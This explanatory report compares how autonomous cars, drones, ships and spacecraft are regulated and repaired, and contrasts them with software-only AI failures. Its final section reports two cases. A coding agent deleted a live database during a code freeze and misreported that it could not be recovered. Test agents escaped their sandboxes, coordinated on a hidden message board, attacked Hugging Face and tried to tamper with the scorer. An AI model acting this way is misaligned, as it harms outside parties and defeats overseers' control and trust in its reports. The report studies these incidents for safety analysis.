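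Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA doesn't approve them before sale. It investigates afterwards and can order a recall. Federal standards cover brakes, lights and airbags, but none covers how well software drives. A vehicle without a steering wheel may need an exemption from standards that assume a driver, and the usual exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

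States decide whether a driverless car may use their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. A company also needs the utilities regulator's permission to carry paying passengers. Texas began to require authorisation in 2026, but relies mainly on the company's own statements that its cars meet the conditions. A state that issues permits can later withdraw or restrict them, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.

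Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before self-driving vehicles are used. Ministers must set safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, although the Act doesn't express it as a crash rate. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives, and journeys with nobody in charge on board also need a licensed operator. A company that withholds or falsifies safety information commits a crime, and its senior managers can be liable too. This provision addresses conduct like Cruise's description of its San Francisco crash. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, so its effect is still unknown.

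Many other countries use United Nations rules under which one national authority approves a type of vehicle and the others accept the result. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It says precisely when the system must avoid a slower car that cuts in. If v is the difference in speed in metres per second, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact is more than

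v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

provided the other car was visible shortly beforehand. The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second for the delay before the brakes act. For a car travelling 10 metres per second slower, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. A test track can check this in an afternoon.

No list of such formulas could cover city driving. A broader UN text on automated driving, which a working party approved in January 2026, therefore relies on a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, track and road tests, and reports from vehicles in service.

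### Drones: the risk of one delivery flight

European and British authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from an international group of aviation regulators. It assesses a particular operation rather than the drone alone, so an operator might need to provide far more evidence to fly the same drone over a city than over farmland.

Take a delivery drone that is 2 metres across, weighs less than 25 kilograms and can fly at 30 metres a second. It flies 100 metres above a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, outside controlled airspace. Under version 2.5 of SORA, the assessment goes like this:

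1. **Ground risk.** The drone's size and speed and the population density give a score of 6. Each extra point stands for roughly ten times the risk.
2. **Protection on the ground.** The operator subtracts one point because most people are indoors, and another for a parachute shown to reduce the harm about tenfold. The score is now 4.
3. **Air risk.** Low flights over a built-up area in uncontrolled airspace start in class c, on a scale from a to d.
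4. **Required assurance.** A table combines the two results into level IV, on a scale from I to VI. This corresponds to losing control less than once in 10,000 flight hours.
5. **Evidence.** The level determines how strong the evidence must be on 17 subjects, such as maintenance, crew training and the drone's design.

The parachute does not change the level in this example. Without it the ground score would be 5, and the table would still give level IV because of the air risk. If the operator shows that few aircraft use that airspace and the authority accepts class b, the parachute lowers the level from IV to III, which allows one loss of control in 1,000 hours.

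Flight tests alone could support level IV only after about 30,000 hours without a loss of control, so the operator has to rely largely on design evidence. The scores also rest on assumptions that need checking. A suburb's average population density understates the number of people in a school playground at break time. The point credited for a parachute is justified only if something triggers the parachute when it is needed. Amazon's MK30 drones cut their own power in flight because their software had wrongly calculated that they were on the ground, and a parachute that depended on the same calculation might not have opened.

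In the United States, most commercial drones still need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace these waivers for routine flights below 400 feet (122 metres) by drones of up to 1,320 pounds (599 kilograms), according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* notes that responsibility would move from the pilot to the organisation, which would have to manage maintenance, oversight and safety across its fleet. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted industry standards instead of seeking the full certification used for airliners.

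The most disputed part of the proposal is its right-of-way rule. Drones would have to keep clear of crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but would have priority over many that don't. This makes the drone's task easier, since it can receive a broadcast more reliably than it can spot a small aircraft by camera. It also shifts the work of avoiding collisions to the pilots of gliders and old light aircraft, who may struggle to see a drone. In January 2026 the FAA asked for further comments on the broadcasting question (FAA, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*). As of 3 December, the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July, with a deadline of 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

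### Ships: a code built from goals

The IMO adopted its voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) applies to individual functions, so it can cover a fully crewed ship with self-steering navigation. The ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, approves the design in steps, starting with a preliminary design, followed by tests and simulations, and then final approval. The owner must describe the ship's operating conditions and show that the ship has fallbacks if it leaves them. The risk assessment must consider events that could disable several systems at once, which was the weakness in the survey vessel's safety case.

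The navigation chapter shows what "goal-based" means. Its goal is safe navigation, and one requirement under that goal is that the system can follow the COLREGs. The expected performance is that decisions to change course or speed are "timely" and within safe operating limits. The code gives no number of minutes or degrees, so it doesn't settle how early a ship should turn under the COLREGs. The programmer has to choose a number and persuade a flag state that it is good enough.

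Other provisions are more definite. The ship must keep its data for at least 30 days, and people must be able to override the navigation system through controls independent of it. A remote operations centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates, and DNV explains that a centre running ships under three flags must therefore satisfy three administrations. Before operators approved for one ship take on a second, the flag state may have to review its approval.

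The master remains responsible throughout and may work ashore if nobody is aboard, but must be on the ship if anyone is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, though only one can be in charge at a time. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) analyses a late draft of the code and sees a contradiction between autonomous functions and compulsory human oversight. She also asks whether pollution from an autonomous ship would count as pollution under the law of the sea, which defines it as something people cause.

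A ship can steer itself while someone retains the power to intervene, so the contradiction is smaller than it seems. The harder, practical problem is keeping operators "always able and prepared" to take over without risk to the task, as the adopted text expects. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed nearly 26 seconds to resume control. Operators usually have that much time in open water but may not in a harbour.

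The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) specifies that the code covers only cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, although governments are invited to apply it to smaller ones where practicable. The code also excludes government ships on non-commercial service. Both limits excluded the SeaTrac research vessel lost on Lake Erie. The national standards requested by the NTSB could fill this gap. Britain already has such standards. Its Workboat Code requires operators of small remotely controlled vessels to have the same kinds of qualification as crews, and each vessel to have one designated master at a time, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators*. The hypothetical survey vessel would have to meet that code before it entered a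 British wind farm.

IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version of its voluntary code for autonomous ships by 1 July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). IMO plans to learn first from ships that use the voluntary code, but in May the committee ran out of time to decide how to collect their data and postponed the decision to its December meeting. Because so few autonomous ships are in service, even well-organised data collection may produce only a handful of cases by 2030.

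### Space: protecting everyone except the mission

The FAA's launch licensing rules protect people uninvolved in the flight by limiting the expected number of public casualties to 1 in 10,000 per launch. The regulator pays close attention to when a rocket that has gone off course should destroy itself. On many rockets, an onboard system now makes that decision automatically. For the most hazardous flights, the system must be 99.9% reliable with 95% confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, so manufacturers combine tests of the parts with analysis of the design.

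Satellite licences deal mainly with radio frequencies, collisions and debris. American applicants have had to show that their satellite has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object while in orbit, and that it will leave low orbit within five years of finishing its work. These requirements don't cover whether a Moon lander interprets its altimeter correctly. If the lander crashes in an empty crater, its owner and customers bear the loss, and they accepted that risk.

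Mission reviews are meant to protect the spacecraft itself. At NASA, experts from outside the project examine the design at set stages and can send it back for more work. They look at onboard decisions because a wrong one could end the mission, but their conclusions apply only to the plan they reviewed. ispace's first lander, for example, flew to a landing site that the company chose after the critical design review.

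The rules become much stricter when people are nearby. A cargo craft that approaches the International Space Station must remain safe after any two failures that could otherwise be catastrophic. It must hold or retreat at set points if its navigation data look wrong, and the crew can order it to back away. DART had no such outside check when it hit its target satellite in 2005.

### Goals or fixed rules, and who should check

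A fixed rule such as Regulation 157's formula is cheap to test and hard to dispute. It also makes different makers' machines more predictable to one another, which matters at a junction or when two ships meet. But a company can satisfy every test and still build a car that can't handle a police roadblock. Rules that set goals instead cover cases nobody foresaw and don't tie makers to today's sensors.

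The drawback of goal-based rules is that a regulator has to judge each argument, and some lack the engineers to do it. This is a particular worry at sea because shipowners can choose where to register. A flag state with few specialists and an interest in fees could become the most lenient in interpreting a word such as "timely". A sensible approach would be to set numerical requirements where machines must coordinate or where a simple test exists, and to set goals for the rest, with published examples of arguments that regulators accepted and rejected.

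Self-assessment draws on the developer's knowledge of the machine, which is better than anyone else's, but the developer also has the most to gain from a favourable answer. The Alauda drone that flew away at Goodwood had permission to fly based on an operating safety case. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had reviewed the document but had not inspected the drone, and accident investigators later found that several statements in the document were untrue. The drone also had poor soldering, which could not have been detected from the paperwork alone.

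An outside reviewer isn't enough to make a safety case reliable either. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and an independent adviser had endorsed it without examining the work properly. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had left more than 40% of the identified hazards open, and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

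Independent review helps only if the reviewers can inspect the machine, run their own tests and see the raw data, and won't lose their next contract for refusing approval. Paying someone to look for flaws in the safety case is also worthwhile, because people who set out to confirm that a machine is safe tend to find that it is. For the survey vessel, an hour in one-metre waves with a fishing skipper who knows the wind farm might reveal more than another hundred trials in calm water.

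## Repairing a fleet in service and keeping public trust

A safety case describes a machine as it was when somebody approved it. Waymo regularly releases new software for its cars, so the approved version doesn't stay on the road for long. The company also uses these updates to repair the cars. Between September 2025 and November 2026 it had to repair three defects, involving school buses, flooded roads and freeway work zones.

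### One update, every car

When a human driver learns from a near miss, nobody else's driving improves. A company that runs a fleet can pass the lesson on to every car. The school-bus defect went through the usual steps, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

1. **Report.** On 22 September 2025 a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring.
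2. **Diagnosis.** In October, engineers who were studying a rise in such events traced the behaviour to a recent software release.
3. **Fix.** They changed the software, and on 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next scheduled release.
4. **Test.** Waymo validated the change, though it doesn't describe the tests.
5. **Release.** The new software reached all 3,067 affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.
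6. **Check.** The company then had to find out whether the behaviour had stopped, which can take months if the behaviour is rare.

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after it had updated the last car. For a software defect, a recall is mainly a formal notice to the regulator, and no car has to be taken to a garage.

An update can also spread a mistake, and an earlier one had caused this defect. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and drive the car past the bus to clear the road. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known event came about a week later.

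Cars with the same software can repeat a mistake even without an update. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. The two collisions led to Waymo's first recall. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (2026) counts six recalls by June 2026.

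Releasing software in stages limits the damage, but it mostly catches common faults. Suppose each car meets one stopped school bus per school day, and a new release mishandles one meeting in 500. If 30 cars try it for a week, they meet 150 buses, and there is a 74% chance that nothing goes wrong. In the same week, 3,000 cars would commit about 30 violations. In a July trial, the cars would meet hardly any school buses.

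### School buses after the fix

NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025 because of a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and drove around the front of it. The car passed close to children getting off, then continued past the stop arm on the other side.

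In a letter of 20 November 2025, Austin's school district, which had cameras on its buses, listed 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). Five had happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that its updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the updates until 17 November, so its assurance was premature, and the five violations are only weak evidence against the fix.

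The later counts are better evidence. The district had recorded its 20th violation by 1 December, and Education Week (2026) reports 23 by late January. Allowing for holidays, that is four in about six school weeks, or 0.7 a week. At the old rate, we would expect nine, and four or fewer would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. So the fix probably helped in Austin but did not end the violations. Atlanta's count rose from six in early December to nine in January, although some of the added cases may be older ones that the schools found later.

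One likely reason is that the violations had several causes. The recall covered cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus but set off too early. But an Austin schools official told School Transportation News, in *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, that some cars didn't stop at all. In January, another car stopped correctly and drove on only after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, fewer than Austin alone had counted by then.

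On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 cars to determine whether the repair was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The repair may still have made incidents less frequent. If, for example, 30 incidents happened in the nine weeks before the repair and 40 in the 35 school weeks after it, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had fallen by two-thirds. The real numbers aren't available because NHTSA withheld the total from its public filing, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

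According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, as in the first event in Waymo's recall report.

Waymo also claimed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This could be true. The Austin official said the district sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes by drivers of all kinds, but a fair comparison also needs the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers each met. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every car. Publishing it would do more to test Waymo's claim than any count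 of citations.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing but not stopping, so better sensors alone would not have fixed it.

The same day, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating conditions, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It recalled 3,791 cars in May, while still developing a permanent remedy.

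Later that month, videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. The company then suspended service in six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2025). The interim limits applied only to faster roads and depended on someone predicting where water would collect. The cars could still enter floodwater wherever the limits didn't keep them out. It's unclear whether the Atlanta streets fell outside the limits or the prediction failed.

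### Freeway work zones

Waymo had to repair its freeway driving repeatedly in 2026. The dates up to June come from Waymo's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the November dates come from Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them |
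| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | New software reaches all the cars. Freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a work zone on US 101 |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic |
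| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends paid freeway rides everywhere |

Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026) puts the return to freeways in July.

Waymo aimed each repair at the previous failure. After Phoenix, it concentrated on planned and announced closures, but in May the cars entered a work zone by driving between cones from the next lane. The June software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car inside them. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected a possible work zone. If the car on 6 November didn't detect one, that improvement wouldn't have applied to the patrol vehicles ahead of it.

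The 13 incursions in April and May happened on only three days, because cars with the same software tended to make the same mistake at the same place. The repair should therefore be judged more by the number of days with incursions than by the number of cars involved. There were three such days in the first 27 weeks of freeway service. At that rate, if the repair had done nothing, we would expect about two more in the 19 weeks after 25 June, with a 12% chance of none. A clean record up to early November would therefore have been only modest evidence that the repair worked, and Waymo's record was not clean.

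California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the repairs made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo must now show that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Philip Koopman points out in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that Waymo has a strong commercial reason to return to freeways quickly, because airport trips depend on them.

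### What the public record leaves out

Waymo repaired its cars quickly by car industry standards, and it reported no collisions from the school-bus defect or the November work-zone incidents. But similar behaviour returned after the first remedy for each of the three defects. The most likely explanation is that Waymo correctly fixed some causes of the behaviour while others remained.

Outsiders can't confirm this. The "Description of the cause" field is blank in all three recall reports. For the school buses, Waymo explains the mechanism elsewhere in the form. For the work zones, it says only that the cars gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. A car that doesn't recognise a work zone needs better perception, whereas one that recognises it and enters anyway needs different priorities. In the first version of the work-zone report, filed eight days before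 freeway driving began to resume, Waymo promised little more than "software improvements" and new procedures.

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, since a full diagnosis could reveal how their software works. But Waymo could publish how often its cars encountered a stopped school bus or a work zone, and how often they responded wrongly, without revealing any code. Publishing these figures for each software version would let outsiders see whether a repair had worked.

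Testing with people who know the hazard is also useful. Testimony filed with the Oregon Legislature describes a trial in which Waymo brought two cars and a school official supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. A parking lot test can show whether the cars recognise each type of bus, but it can't reproduce a busy road where other drivers are passing the bus illegally.

### What people say, and what restores their trust

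Survey results on trust in driverless vehicles vary widely with the question asked. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults whether they would want to ride in one, and 37% said yes. In early 2025, the American Automobile Association (AAA) asked drivers whether they would trust a self-driving vehicle, be afraid to ride in one or feel unsure. Only 13% chose trust, and about six in ten chose fear. Someone who is curious but nervous might say yes to Pew and choose fear in AAA's survey, so the gap between the two results doesn't show that trust collapsed after 2021. In AAA's own surveys, the share choosing trust rose from 9% the year before.

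National samples also consist mostly of people who have never ridden in a robotaxi. In San Francisco, where the cars are common, the local political group GrowSF found that voter support rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in July 2025. These surveys all predate the three recalls, so they can't show how the repeated failures affected trust.

A passenger can lose trust in a driverless car within seconds. Elliot Slade told CBS News that his Waymo sped up while driving through a freeway work zone in May, with police behind it, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. An explanation from the car might have helped, depending on its content. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo and colleagues (2015) had 64 people drive a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Drivers preferred a message giving the reason, such as "obstacle ahead", and drove better with it than with one describing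 only the action, such as "the car is braking". When the two messages were combined, they drove most safely but felt worse. Robotaxi passengers don't drive, so the findings about feelings probably apply to them better than those about driving.

The timing of an apology matters too. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette and colleagues put 319 people through a simulated evacuation with a robot guide that had already made a mistake. An apology or a promise to do better restored trust when the robot offered it while asking people to follow it again, but not straight after the mistake. Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes, and no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust in it.

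Both experiments measured whether trust returned, but not whether it was warranted. People can trust a machine too readily. In another study by Robinette and colleagues, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), 26 people followed a robot when smoke filled a building, although half of them had just seen it lose its way. If a company learns to apologise well without repairing its cars, its customers' trust will reflect the cars' safety less accurately. Cruise, by contrast, damaged its relationship with regulators by leaving out the most important fact about its crash.

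### A request from Austin's schools

Surveys about riding in driverless cars don't cover children at a bus stop. In its November 2025 letter, Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 p.m. into the evening. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the pause would have lasted until Waymo had completed its updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

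Waymo refused. According to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025), the district's police chief said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. On 24 November, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop operating during those hours and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later.

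Waymo's refusal can be defended. The demand covered more than eight hours a day, no company can guarantee perfect compliance, and some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who also pass school buses. But Waymo restricted its cars within a day of the San Antonio flood and the May work-zone incursions. It could have offered the schools a narrower restriction, such as keeping its cars off known bus routes at pick-up times until a few weeks of data showed that the fix worked. That would have given the district a reason to trust the repair other than the company's word.

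### Vessels with nobody aboard

People at sea may not know that a nearby vessel is uncrewed. The collision regulations prescribe special lights and shapes for ships that are fishing, towing or in several other situations, but none for ships with nobody aboard. A skipper who sees a small vessel ahead may assume that someone on it is keeping a lookout and will answer the radio. The SeaTrac research vessel on Lake Erie had no horn and couldn't avoid traffic, and an approaching boater couldn't have learned either fact from the standard signals.

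In 2022 Iranian forces seized three uncrewed American sailing vessels in two incidents, saying the vessels were a danger to navigation, and later released them. That may not have been the real motive, but a vessel with no one aboard can easily look abandoned.

Labelling a vessel only as "uncrewed" would be of limited use, because some uncrewed vessels avoid traffic and others merely hold position. Other skippers need to know whether the vessel will move out of their way. A vessel that can't do so should broadcast that fact and show it by day and night. Marking may lead people to test a vessel they know will yield, or steal from one they know is empty. But people are likely to notice before long that a small vessel has nobody aboard, so secrecy offers little protection.

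Other machines already carry some marking. American rules require most drones to broadcast their identity and position by radio, which helps the police more than it helps a person who sees one overhead. Mercedes-Benz has permission in California and Nevada to use turquoise lights on cars that are driving themselves. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise by their sensors, but they may become harder to recognise as sensors shrink.

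### Repairing ships, drones and distant spacecraft

Ships are harder to update than taxis because few of them are alike. One ship may combine a radar, an autopilot and a chart display from three makers, so a fix that works on it may cause problems on another. An autonomous ship may also need its flag state's approval for a significant change. These obstacles slow the spread of bad updates, but they also leave old faults unfixed. For example, the ferry *Marco Polo* ran aground after its outdated GPS receiver set the date back by 19 years.

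Delivery drones are more like robotaxis because they return to base after each flight and the operator can ground or update the whole fleet overnight. Like Waymo, Amazon can also spread a mistake this way. Its two drones that shut down in mid-air in Oregon had just received a faulty update. With privately owned drones, each owner decides when to install new software, and some never do.

A spacecraft is usually the only one of its kind, so engineers can't try an update on a few others first. They test it on a duplicate or a simulator on Earth and try to keep a working version of the software in the spacecraft's memory. In November 2023 Voyager 1 began to send unreadable data because a memory chip in one of its computers had failed. No free space in that computer's memory was large enough for the lost code, so engineers divided it into pieces, stored them in different places and corrected every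 reference between them. They sent the first piece on 18 April 2024. The signal took 22.5 hours to reach the spacecraft, and the reply showing that the repair had worked took as long to return.

A command meant to fix a fault on Mars Global Surveyor led to the loss of the spacecraft. Engineers sent the command in June 2006 to correct a mismatch between the spacecraft's two computers, but it wrote data to the wrong place in memory. Nothing seemed wrong until November, when a solar panel moved too far and the spacecraft turned in a way that exposed a battery to the Sun, causing it to overheat. The faulty command had also left the main antenna pointing the wrong way, so the spacecraft couldn't report its condition, and NASA never regained control.

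## How these failures differ from those of software-only AI

NASA had no copy of Mars Global Surveyor to restore after the faulty command. Software-only AI acts through text, code or network services and controls no vehicle or robot. Three well-documented failures only partly support the common assumption that its mistakes are therefore easier to undo and stop, and less dangerous to outsiders.

### Three software failures

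Knight Capital was an American broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router was conventional software without a learned model, but it split up customers' orders and sent them to the market without human approval. In late July 2012 a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what followed:

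1. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003, but it was still on the eighth server.
2. On the morning of 1 August, orders with this setting reached the eighth server and started the old function.
3. The function should have stopped once it had filled an order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that told it when to stop, and had never retested it, so the server kept sending orders.

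A trading error at Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The company lost over $460 million, which brought it close to bankruptcy, and later paid a $12 million fine (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013).

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. It then wrote that he could not restore an earlier version, but Lemkin reported that the restoration did work, in posts reproduced by LatestLY. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

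The third case is larger. In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents through a difficult cybersecurity test, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Agents got out of their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

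The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasises their attempts to look up solutions, whereas Greenblatt found that their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported an autonomous attacker, but the company couldn't identify the model behind it. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day.

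### Seven points of comparison

| | Physical case | Software case |
|---|---|---|
| Can the harm be undone? | No: Uber's car killed a pedestrian in Tempe | Yes: Lemkin recovered the database |
| Who or what sets the deadline? | Gravity and fuel, for ispace's first lander | The stock market's opening time, for Knight |
| Is halting safe? | No: Schiaparelli could not pause its descent | Mostly: Knight could have disconnected its router |
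| Where does the error start? | A misread world: Cruise's software placed the woman beside the car | An exploited goal: OpenAI's agents tried to get a passing score by cheating |
| How fast and far does it spread? | A faulty Waymo release reached most of the fleet, and violations followed over weeks | One faulty Knight server traded in 154 stocks within 45 minutes |
| Who is exposed? | A rower, when VICAR 602 hit his scull | Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test |
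| Who investigates, and with what? | The NTSB, with legal powers and Uber's vehicle data | OpenAI and two outside groups, with transcripts that OpenAI supplied |

Most of these contrasts are weaker in other cases. Lemkin got his data back because a usable copy survived. OpenAI's agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and nobody can be sure of retrieving every copy. Knight couldn't undo its trades at will either. It had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold, and the loss came from getting out of those positions. Software engineers can at least prepare for a mistake by keeping a backup that the program can't reach, but there is no equivalent for a pedestrian hit by a car.

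Software can also leave people less time than a car does. Knight's router averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second, and the final loss works out at about $10 million a minute. But Knight's staff had a warning from 8:01 a.m., well before the market opened at 9:30, when an internal system began sending them emails that named the old function. It sent 97, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Replit's agent had no deadline, since the freeze allowed it to wait indefinitely. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents created deadlines for one another. When one paused over running unauthorised code, another posted a message to go ahead, with a six-minute limit.

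Halting Knight's router would have kept the loss from growing so fast, though the firm would still have held the unwanted shares. Knight had no procedure for halting it, so the router stayed connected while staff looked for the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run the old function too. Cruise's car also made things worse by acting on a wrong diagnosis when it recorded the wrong kind of impact and pulled over. Whether a safe stop exists depends more on the task than on whether the machine has a body. For example, a parked Mars rover can wait more safely than a broker with billions of dollars in unwanted positions.

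Robotaxi fleets and software-only systems both spread errors by running many copies of the same program. But a car does harm only where it meets the situation that triggers the fault, such as a work zone, whereas Knight's faulty server was connected to the whole market. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%. OpenAI's agents also spread errors by passing methods and goals to one another on the message board, where more than 50 had posted within a few hours of the first message. A company can predict the effects of shared software more easily than the effects of plans that agents send one another.

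Hugging Face and the rower in Baltimore were both outsiders harmed by someone else's test. The operators of the vessel, VICAR 602, had switched off its collision avoidance, and OpenAI had reduced its safeguards. A test on a river can endanger only people nearby, but a program that reaches the internet can affect a company anywhere. The clearest difference in these cases is that the software caused financial losses and damaged data and computer systems, while the vessel could have killed someone.

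### Misread worlds and exploited goals

Published accidents involving physical machines mostly show three kinds of error. Some machines misread their surroundings, as Cruise's car did. Others relied on a wrong assumption about, for example, the height of a tree or the terrain under a lander. In several cases, including Baltimore and Tempe, people failed to supervise properly. The Hugging Face attack looks different because the agents understood the computer systems well enough to break into them, and the problem was their goal.

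But only Knight's case, of the three software cases, fits that description. Its router did exactly what its old code specified, and the error was in the deployment. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the database could be restored, which is a mistaken belief about its surroundings. OpenAI's agents made a similar mistake. Many had already obtained the answer by cheating, but they inferred from a public description of the test that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so their continued attacks on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

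Poor supervision is also common to both kinds of failure. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. As with Knight's emails, the people who could have stopped the system either didn't have the information or didn't use it.

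One possible reason goal exploitation is so rare in physical accident reports is that vehicles have narrower goals and fewer ways to pursue them. A typical planner picks the path with the lowest penalty, but it can't read about its own scoring system or edit it. OpenAI's agents could write programs, use tools and search for information. They were under strong pressure to succeed and rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI says that none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

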